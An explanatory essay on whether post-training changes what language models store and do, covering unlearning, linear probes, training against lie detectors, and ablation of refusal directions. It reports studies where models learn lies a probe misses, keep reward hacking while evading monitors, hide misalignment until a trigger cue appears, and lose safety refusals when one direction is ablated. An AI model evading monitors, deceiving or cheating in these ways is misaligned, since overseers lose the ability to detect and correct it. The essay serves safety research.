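# Whether training a language model to behave differently changes what it represents, knows and does

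## What it means for a trained behaviour to have really changed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, refuse some requests, stay neutral on contested subjects, or respond as if it had never seen certain material. People disagree about how deeply this further training changes the model. A model that gives a new answer may have lost the old information, or it may still hold that information but no longer express it.

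A commercial chatbot will usually refuse to reproduce a chapter of a recent novel, although the novel may well have been in its training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 81 copyrighted books and three commercial-scale models, all of which refused to produce long verbatim excerpts on request. One of them, GPT-4o, was also given plot summaries to write up as prose, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words of an original. After further training on other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the test books from plot summaries alone, with single runs of more than 460 words. The percentage somewhat overstates the result, since it counts every matching run of five words or more and most of the runs were short. The long runs are harder to dismiss, and practice at the task cannot have caused them, because training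 on machine-written stories produced almost none.

Llama 3.1 gives a cleaner comparison because Meta published it both before and after training it as an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced the books, but the later one hardly did until further training led it to reproduce most of the text.

### How a model is trained, and what happens inside it

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that each layer turns the data into a more abstract form, and that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes.

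In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has not been trained to act as an assistant. All later training that shapes behaviour is called post-training, and it usually combines several methods. In fine-tuning on examples, the model learns to imitate sample dialogues. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

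*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that its largest model took about 47 days for pretraining and two short follow-up stages, and about nine days for post-training, including repeated runs with different settings. But the length of a training stage is a poor guide to how deeply it changes a model, because even a short stage can alter the weights in every layer.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for each token it reads. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how the activation at one position can depend on earlier positions but not later ones, and how the answer comes from the last position after the final layer. A fact can therefore be present partway through the computation and never reach the answer.

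Researchers can compare activations by arithmetic. For example, they can average the activations for many true sentences and subtract the average for many false ones. The difference gives a direction in the space of activations along which truth varies, and a new sentence's position along that direction gives an estimate of whether it is true. Researchers often make such estimates with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations.

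### Four things that can change separately

"The model's behaviour changed" may refer to its answers to direct questions, its other outputs and actions, the computation inside it, or the information its weights store. The other outputs and actions include stories, code, replies in other languages, and tool calls, which are actions the model takes through software, such as querying a database. Direct answers are by far the easiest to test, but a change in them shows little about whether the rest has changed. An assistant might refuse to state a prejudice and still apply it when a recruitment program uses it to rank applicants.

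Laubrock's experiments found that a model can hold the right information internally and still answer wrongly. One experiment used negated statements about geography, of the form "this city is not in that country". Laubrock scored how well models told true from false on a scale where 0 is guessing, 4.54 is perfect, and a negative score means the answers tend to be reversed. In the base version of a model called Apertus, a probe on the activations scored 4.54, while the model's answers scored −0.88. Fine-tuning on examples raised the answers' score to 4.54 and left the probe's score unchanged, so post-training had fixed how the model used information that the base model already computed.

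The repair does seem to have changed the model internally. Laubrock swapped layers between the two versions and traced the repair mainly to layers 9 to 16, well before the output. In a second model, OLMo 2, the activations for the statement itself carried 82% of the repair at layer 12. A probe that already scores perfectly can't score any higher after a change like that, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the change.

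*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) offers a vocabulary for such cases. It treats a behaviour as occupying a region of activation space, with a direction and a threshold that turn a position in the region into an output. Post-training can move the region, send inputs to different places within the existing region, or alter the direction or threshold. For example, a count of refusals would rise whether a model came to represent dangerous requests in a new way, sorted more requests towards the dangerous end of the existing region, or started refusing at a lower level of danger.

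A model's stored information can also change without a matching change in its outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a developer retrains an image model without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman. The new model might still draw something very like him, because such models generalise beyond their training examples.

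### Erasure, suppression and conditional change

Training can change a behaviour in three ways that are easy to confuse. Erasure means that nobody can recover the information from the model. Suppression means that the information stays in the model but something stops it from reaching the output. A conditional change holds for some inputs but not others. These categories overlap, since a conditional change is often suppression that fails on some inputs. Erasure and suppression differ in whether the information remains in the weights, whereas "conditional" describes which inputs the new behaviour covers.

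Suppose a model's pretraining data included a handbook on making a poison. Its developer produces three versions, all trained to decline requests about poisons. For the first, the developer repeats the pretraining without the handbook. The other two keep the original pretraining. The second learns to refuse questions about the handbook in any setting, while the third learns refusals only from ordinary chat questions. A tester then asks each version 100 questions.

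| Invented results, out of 100 questions | Erasure | Suppression | Conditional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals when asked directly | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Refusals when the same questions come inside a programming task | 98 | 98 | 35 |
| Correct answers about unseen pages, after brief training on other pages | 2 | 70 | 70 |

The top row cannot distinguish the versions, because a model only has to recognise that a question is about poison to refuse it, whether or not it stores the recipe. The middle row reveals the conditional change, and the bottom row reveals the stored text. The bottom row has to use pages left out of the extra training, because otherwise the tester would only measure what that training had just taught.

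Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built something close to this with real models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were trained further on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A newly initialised model that had been trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The outputs of all three matched before this further training, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still held. The models were small and Korean had been half of the training text, so it is unclear how well the result applies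 to a single fact in a very large model.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes changes in behaviour that depend on the context of the prompt. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but when the trip became a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. The same group also took models that had turned broadly malicious after training on insecure code and tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The repaired models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues that resembled the code, so someone who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the repair had worked.

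### What counts as real depends on the claim

A company that wants its chatbot never to insult users only needs training to suppress insults in every situation where people will use it. The model can still know insults, and it would be bad at moderating a forum if it didn't. But if a company announces that its model no longer contains dangerous knowledge, that is true only if training has erased the knowledge from the weights. The difference between suppression and erasure matters most when the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

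Work on unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, now makes the same distinction. The review *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it, and treats suppression as the more practical aim because complete removal is hard to guarantee. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, match the depth of change to the threat. They accept suppression for copyrighted text. For memorised personal data, they also require weaker internal representations, and for hazardous knowledge, they require a model equivalent to one that never saw the material. None of the methods they reviewed reliably meets the last standard.

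Their verdict on copyright holds only for one kind of complaint. If the worry is that users will extract a novel, blocking the output deals with it for as long as the block holds. But Liu and colleagues point out that OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Refusals can't support that claim, because it is about what the models store. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues note that a person who asks a company to delete their data under European law may be asking for something unrelated to what the model outputs.

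### Where the worry came from

The suspicion that training hides things is older than today's chatbots. Earlier language software gave each word a fixed list of numbers, a word vector, and these vectors absorbed stereotypes from the text behind them. A standard measure of a word's gender bias was its position along the direction from "she" to "he":

bias(*w*) = *w* · (*he* − *she*)

One well-known method of "debiasing" set this quantity to zero for words that ought to be neutral. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that had been most biased and used an algorithm to sort them into two groups by their vectors alone. The groups matched the words' original gender associations with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. The method had removed the bias its designers measured, but bias remained in how the words related to each other. For example, "nurse"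 was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still near "receptionist" and "teacher".

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of this idea for assistants in *LIMA*. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. As evidence, they fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons. That is impressive for so little data, but judges' preferences depend partly on style, which the hypothesis says fine-tuning teaches.

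*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) put the idea to harder tests and called it "at best, an over-simplification". On mathematics problems, a handful of training examples was enough to set the style of a model's answers, but accuracy kept improving with more examples. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, supported the hypothesis. With examples and hints in the prompt, and no further training, base models gave answers that were as close to an assistant's answers as the assistant's were to one another.

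Part of the quarrel was over words, since the hypothesis had no precise definition that both sides accepted. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*, they ask how long the shortest program *P* must be that reaches the target with the model's help:

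C(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with *θ*) ≥ *δ* }

If a short program is enough to make a model perform a task well, most of what the task requires was already in the model. On a test of school mathematics, the base models scored below 30%. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that would work, so such figures only show that a program this short is enough.

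Much of post-training looks superficial by this definition because it adds little information. The change can still extend beyond the surface of the network, as Laubrock found. The definition also doesn't settle the case of the novel. It measures how little one must add to a model to bring out an ability, whereas a developer who says that something is gone has to show that no such addition will bring it back.

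## Reading a model's activations with probes

When a model stops giving certain answers, its activations may still contain the information behind them. A probe is the simplest tool for checking this. Probes take little effort to build, but their scores are easy to misread.

### How a linear probe works

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a fairly typical procedure to build probes for toxic language in a small model, Gemma 3 1B. They gave the model toxic comments from online discussions and let it write a reply of up to 64 tokens to each. They recorded the activations at every layer as the model wrote and averaged them over each reply, which gave one list of numbers per layer. They labeled the replies using toxicity ratings from a separate program. They then fitted a classifier for each layer on 500 replies, kept the layer that did best on other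 replies, and used 50 held-out replies to choose the cutoff between toxic and harmless.

The classifier itself is little more than a weighted sum. Write *h* for an activation, *w* for a list of weights of the same length, and *b* for a constant. A logistic probe estimates the probability *p* that the text has the property as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Fitting the probe means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise its errors on the labelled examples, plus a penalty on large weights:

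−Σ [ *y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*) ] + λ‖*w*‖²

Here *y* is 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which makes the probe less sensitive to tiny accidental differences. A ridge probe uses the same penalty with squared errors and has a direct solution, *w* = (*H*ᵀ*H* + λ*I*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*y*, where the rows of *H* are the activations, *I* is the identity matrix and the labels are usually +1 and −1. For both probes, *w* is a direction in the space of activations.

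Accuracy depends on the chosen cutoff, so researchers often report AUROC. This is the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Why a high score can mean nothing

An activation usually contains thousands of numbers, while a probing dataset may contain only a few hundred examples. A linear probe can then fit almost any labelling of its training examples, even a random one.

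Take three sentences whose activations have just three numbers each:

A = (1, 1, 0), B = (0, 1, 1), C = (1, 1, 1)

Toss a coin for each sentence to give it the label +1 or −1, and call the labels *a*, *b* and *c*. The weights

*w* = (*c* − *b*, *a* + *b* − *c*, *c* − *a*)

reproduce those labels exactly, however the coins fall. If they give +1, −1, +1, the weights are (2, −1, 0) and the weighted sums come out at 1, −1 and 1. If they give +1, +1, −1, the weights are (−2, 3, −2) and the sums again match. All eight labellings are equally easy to fit, so perfect accuracy on these sentences reveals nothing about them. A fourth sentence gives the game away. For D = (1, 0, 1), the first set of weights gives +2 and the second gives −4, so the prediction depends entirely on the coins.

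The same algebra applies to full-size activations. If there are no more examples than dimensions, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a probe can fit any set of labels perfectly. Wehner and Fritz had 500 training replies and activations of more than a thousand numbers, so accuracy on those replies would have been worthless as evidence. They also fitted ten probes, each to a separate set of 500 replies. The average cosine similarity between the resulting directions was only 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Many directions can evidently separate toxic from harmless replies, so it would be a mistake to call any one of them the model's toxicity direction.

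Held-out examples deal with the crudest form of the problem. Researchers can also shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the held-out score doesn't fall to about chance, the procedure is producing part of the result. Choosing layers often causes trouble. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, fitted truth probes to 1,600 statements and kept the layers where the probe reached an AUROC of 0.95 on its own training data. An overfitted probe can reach that score, so the paper also checked the chosen layers on held-out statements.

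A probe can score well on held-out data by memorising words that also appear in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much this can matter, using probes that identified a word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word.

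A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A more flexible probe, with an extra non-linear layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the flexible one. The flexible probe's high score was therefore weak evidence about grammar in ELMo. Selectivity also changed which layer looked best. A linear probe scored 0.6 points higher on the first layer than on the second in the real task, but it was 5.4 points more selective on the second.

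A control is useful only if it accounts for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer when patched into an attempt to answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how far along the reasoning was. One of the controls therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes still outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

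One weakness of control tasks is that they assume a model's activations can't encode random labels. Activations do encode which word the model is reading, and Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend only on the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the other tests had suggested the opposite.

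It also helps to hold out whole categories from the probe's training data. A probe trained to detect false statements about geography may have learned which city names tend to appear in them. Testing it on statements about chemistry will reveal this, while testing it on new sentences about the same cities won't. Holding out categories is especially important when topic and label tend to coincide, as they do in probes of politically censored models.

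### Information the model has but may not use

If a probe passes all these checks, the activation contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may still not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that earlier processing can leave behind information that no later layer uses. Laubrock's negated statements were an example of this.

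*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may represent each applicant's gender without letting it affect the score, or it may give women lower scores. A probe for gender could be equally accurate in both cases. To tell them apart, one has to change the gender and see whether the score changes.

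*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to refusals. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable there. This doesn't show that the layer produces refusals, because an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusals. Editing the activations would show whether they affect refusals, at least on the prompts tested, so probing studies often go on to remove or add a direction.

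Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a probe with finding hidden knowledge that was already visible in the model's output. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model asked to judge validity answered "yes" every time and was right exactly half the time. But before a model picks a word, it computes a score for every possible word. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, so the model could tell them apart fairly well but was biased towards "yes". Anyone who claims that training has suppressed an answer should check these output scores before using a probe.

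### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers often probe a model before and after training to find out whether training removed some information. They can fit a probe to the original model and apply it unchanged to the trained one. If the probe still scores well, the information lies roughly where it did before. A low score could mean that training removed the information, or only that it rotated and shifted the model's activations. Barez and colleagues note that these rotations and shifts make a probe from one stage of training less accurate at another. Researchers therefore need to fit a second probe to the trained model's own activations.

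The cutoff also needs to be checked. Wehner and Fritz found that their probes still ranked toxic replies above harmless ones after the model was trained further on toxic comments, and they suspect that the scores had mostly just become smaller. If so, a monitor with the old cutoff would have missed toxic replies that still scored higher than harmless ones.

Two separately fitted probes are hard to compare. Their scales differ, and a difference in direction shows little, since ten probes for the same property in the same model barely agreed. Comparing two models therefore requires choosing one direction in advance and running the same texts through both. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) measures drift this way, subtracting a probe's score on the base model's activations from its score on the trained model's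 activations. Because the text is the same, any difference must come from the change in the model.

A third requirement is a baseline model that was never trained on the information. Suppose that after unlearning, a newly fitted probe separates true from false statements about a dangerous chemical with an AUROC of 0.80. If a probe fitted to the baseline reaches 0.78, both probes are probably picking up something general, such as how plausible a sentence sounds, rather than knowledge of the chemical. If the baseline's probe reaches only 0.55, much of the knowledge has probably survived unlearning. Making such a baseline takes a lot of compute because the pretraining has to be repeated, but it has been feasible at moderate size. Barez and colleagues describe a project that trained models of 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to keep out knowledge related to biological hazards. Lee and colleagues'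 English-only model served as the baseline for Korean.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The information may be in another layer or at another token, or the probe may have had too few examples. The information may also be in a form that no weighted sum can read. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each +1 or −1, and a statement is true when they match and false when they differ. True statements are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The two groups have the same average and no straight line separates them, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Fel and colleagues similarly found that standard methods for deleting a concept in vision models left information in the way the numbers varied together, and a probe that could use products of numbers recovered it.

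A probe measures only the activations that a particular text produces, not the model's weights, so it will miss a stored fact that the text doesn't activate. If a probe fails on the model after training, but one built the same way worked on the original model with the same texts, the failure shows that training changed how the model encodes the information at that layer. The information may still be somewhere else in the model.

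### When a probe becomes a training target

A probe that detects lying could be useful for training, since people who rate a model's answers can miss a plausible lie. But training with the probe could also teach the model to lie in ways the probe doesn't catch. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, investigated what determines whether a model learns to be honest or to evade the detector.

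They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which the model has some facts and a user asks about them. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the facts. Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the data and fitted a logistic probe to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The probe then helped to label the rest. The experiment simulated cheap raters, who preferred a lie unless the probe flagged it, and expert raters, who checked the flagged answers and preferred the truth. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth earned 1 and a detected lie earned −1. The truthful answer won a comparison with probability

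P(truth wins) = exp(*R*_truth) / (exp(*R*_truth) + exp(*R*_lie))

An undetected lie therefore beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie beat it about 12% of the time, so in theory the best strategy was still to lie without getting caught.

Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of lies that it flags. They also compared two training methods. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to each question. DPO is a form of preference training that uses only the fixed pairs, so the model never tries out answers of its own. Three of the trained models show the contrast:

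| Training method | Sensitivity of the probe | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of answers once sensitivity fell below roughly 70–75%. With DPO, it rose slowly and stayed under 25% at realistic sensitivities, probably because training gave the model no feedback on which of its own lies went undetected. At a sensitivity of about 70%, a strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model brought GRPO's deception close to zero, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected lies, many of them in the same stilted template.

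The probe always read the original model's activations, even when scoring the trained model's answers, so changes to the trained model's own activations could not have hidden a lie from the probe. Training with GRPO instead produced lies worded in ways that the probe missed. Many of these lies still scored well above honest answers, and a lower cutoff would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. The study used a single dataset, simulated raters and models that earlier training had already made fairly honest, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

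Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with models of up to 405 billion weights. At 99% sensitivity, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. That is encouraging, but 99% sensitivity comes with some false alarms, and these could rise to impractical levels when the team fitted the probe to a different dataset from the one used in training. A developer who has no labelled lies from the right setting would have the same problem.

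A probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work once a model is trained against it. Wong and colleagues trained a small model on coding problems where it could earn reward by cheating, and penalised it whenever a probe or a second language model detected the cheating. In most runs, the model still ended up cheating. The team then made artificial detectors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. These worked as well as the real detectors or better, even when they were less accurate. Unlike random mistakes, a real detector's mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn to exploit. In the runs with a probe, the model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed, and its activations later shifted out of the range the probe could detect.

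Developers can also use a probe more directly, by adjusting the model's weights so that its activations score better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that complied with harmful requests. When the probe stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probe after every training step reduced harmfulness substantially. The same method raised a reasoning model's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of them. However, a probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying a good one, and the models trained to be less harmful hardly ever refused. One of them answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and others produced broken text.

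Fel and colleagues got a seemingly conflicting result on harmful requests, where a fixed direction worked better than probes that they kept updating. The difference probably lies in which model's activations were scored. In the earlier experiment, a fixed probe read a changing model, so a shift in the activations was enough to improve the score. Fel and colleagues ran the text through a frozen copy of the starting model, so only a change in the text could alter the score. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also used a frozen copy in *Features as Rewards*, to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. Their full system cut such claims by 58%, though only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model on its own. The rest came from a second set of probes that flagged doubtful claims so that the model could retract or correct them. The probes that had supplied the reward worked as well on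 the trained model's activations as on the original's.

So training against a probe doesn't always ruin the probe, but its score is no longer independent evidence of what training achieved. A good score could mean that the model improved or only that its activations moved. The probe can also fail when the model does improve. In some of Fel and colleagues' experiments, the model stopped cheating, but the original probe became much less reliable and had to be replaced with a new one.

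A newly fitted probe restores the ability to monitor a model, but it can't show that the model's behaviour has changed. In the failed runs with a fixed probe, new probes could still detect harmfulness in the activations while the model kept complying with harmful requests. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some detectors out of training. Developers who do this still have to check the model's answers with a test that wasn't used in training.

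## Removing or adding a component to see whether the model uses it

A probe can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds, so researchers also change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Removing a component from the activation is called ablation, and adding one is called steering.

### How ablation and steering work

Suppose a probe, or a difference between two averages, has given a direction *v*, scaled to have length 1. For an activation *h*, the number *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of *v*:

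*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If an activation has just two numbers, *h* = (5, 0), and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *v* = 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Ablation subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) and leaves *h*′ = (3.2, −2.4). The result has no component along *v*, because 3.2 × 0.6 − 2.4 × 0.8 = 0.

Steering adds some of the direction instead:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, the activation (5, 0) becomes (6.2, 1.6), and its component along *v* rises from 3 to 5. Steering shifts every text's activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between texts along *v*, whereas ablation removes those differences by setting every component along *v* to zero.

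If a behaviour stops when researchers ablate a direction, the direction was necessary for it. If adding the direction produces the behaviour where it wouldn't normally occur, the direction is sufficient. Neither implies the other. A fire alarm needs power to ring, but switching the power on doesn't set it off. The test button sets it off but plays no part when there is a real fire. Similarly, adding a direction can trigger a behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

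### Whether a model uses what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used ablation to check the conclusions people were drawing from probes. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT could still identify the words in a text, which it had done about 94% of the time before any directions were removed. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

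| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify fairly well where phrases began, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. When the words were hidden from BERT, the same kind of removal lowered its accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions.

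The control matters most in the second row, where removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 82 points and removing random directions lowered it by 38. A large share of the loss would therefore have followed any removal of that size. Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the missing labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing 738 directions had also removed other information.

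### One direction behind refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used ablation and steering to study the behaviour of 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at different layers and token positions to get candidate directions, then kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

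In these tests, the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals, and the models wrote harmful answers. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the physical benefits of yoga, one model replied that the information could be dangerous.

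Ablation barely changed most other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. But scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

The result suggests that these models could still answer harmful requests after safety training, and that their refusals depended heavily on one component. The developer's standard written instructions were sometimes another safeguard. With that component removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without those instructions in the prompt, but to only 22.6% with them. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the component represents. It could be harm or danger instead of refusal.

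Researchers have since looked for similar directions behind political censorship, refusals by models that use tools, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is probably being tested).

### How many refusal directions there are

Later work has revised the idea that a *single* direction controls refusal, though it has not overturned the basic effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by directly optimising their effect on refusal, and found cones of them. When several directions span such a cone, any mixture of them with positive weights also controls refusal, so there are infinitely many such directions.

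The choice of direction affects the side effects of ablation. Qwen 2.5 14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA without ablation, 63.3 after ablating a direction found by the averaging method, and 67.9 after ablating an optimised direction. More than half of the 7.5-point drop with the averaging method therefore came from the particular direction ablated, not from the loss of refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether the directions work independently. When two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model. But later layers can mix them, so a change in one may then alter the other. The team therefore also required that ablating either direction not affect the other in later layers, and they still found several refusal directions that met this condition.

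In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions in three models for 11 categories of requests that models refuse, including dangerous requests, requests too vague to answer, and requests for things a model can't do. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, but adding any of them increased refusals of all kinds. The style of the refusals depended on which direction was added. For example, a direction computed from questions that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that it isn't human.

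That similarity is not very informative, because at the strengths in the main comparison, most of the directions made the models refuse more than 90% of prompts, including harmless ones, which left little room for differences to appear. Ablating the directions revealed larger differences. In Gemma, ablating a direction from a single category reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a varied set of prompts, while ablating a mixed direction, computed from all 11 categories, reversed 81.1%. Ablating the mixed direction reversed 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen, although one single-category direction also reached 73.5% in Qwen.

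Joad and colleagues explain this by features shared across kinds of refusal, plus others specific to each kind. They identified the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied the same tool to a small model's refusal direction. Several features contributed to the direction, but only one accounted for its causal effect. That feature promoted the word "As", which began the model's refusals. In that model, the direction seems to have acted largely by changing how the reply started.

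Refusal is harder to isolate in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four of them in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Ablation made all four comply more often with harmful requests, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered their performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5–30%. With a loss that large, some of the extra compliance might come from general damage to the models.

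The written reasoning also affects whether these models refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that answers sampled from the same chain of thought agreed about refusing much more often than answers from different chains did. A direction taken from the end of the prompt can't capture a decision the model reaches only after several sentences of reasoning.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, investigated what the refusal direction means. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Cases where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one were useful because they separate harmfulness from refusal. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those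 at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues obtained separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, they followed a harmless instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

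The change to "Certainly" is the stronger evidence, because "No" was already the right answer and a push towards refusal might produce that word however the model judged the request. A reader commenting on the team's summary on the forum LessWrong objected that a model that answers "No" hasn't refused to answer. An author agreed in reply that the direction may simply make words typical of refusals more likely, which would fit the small model whose refusal feature promoted "As".

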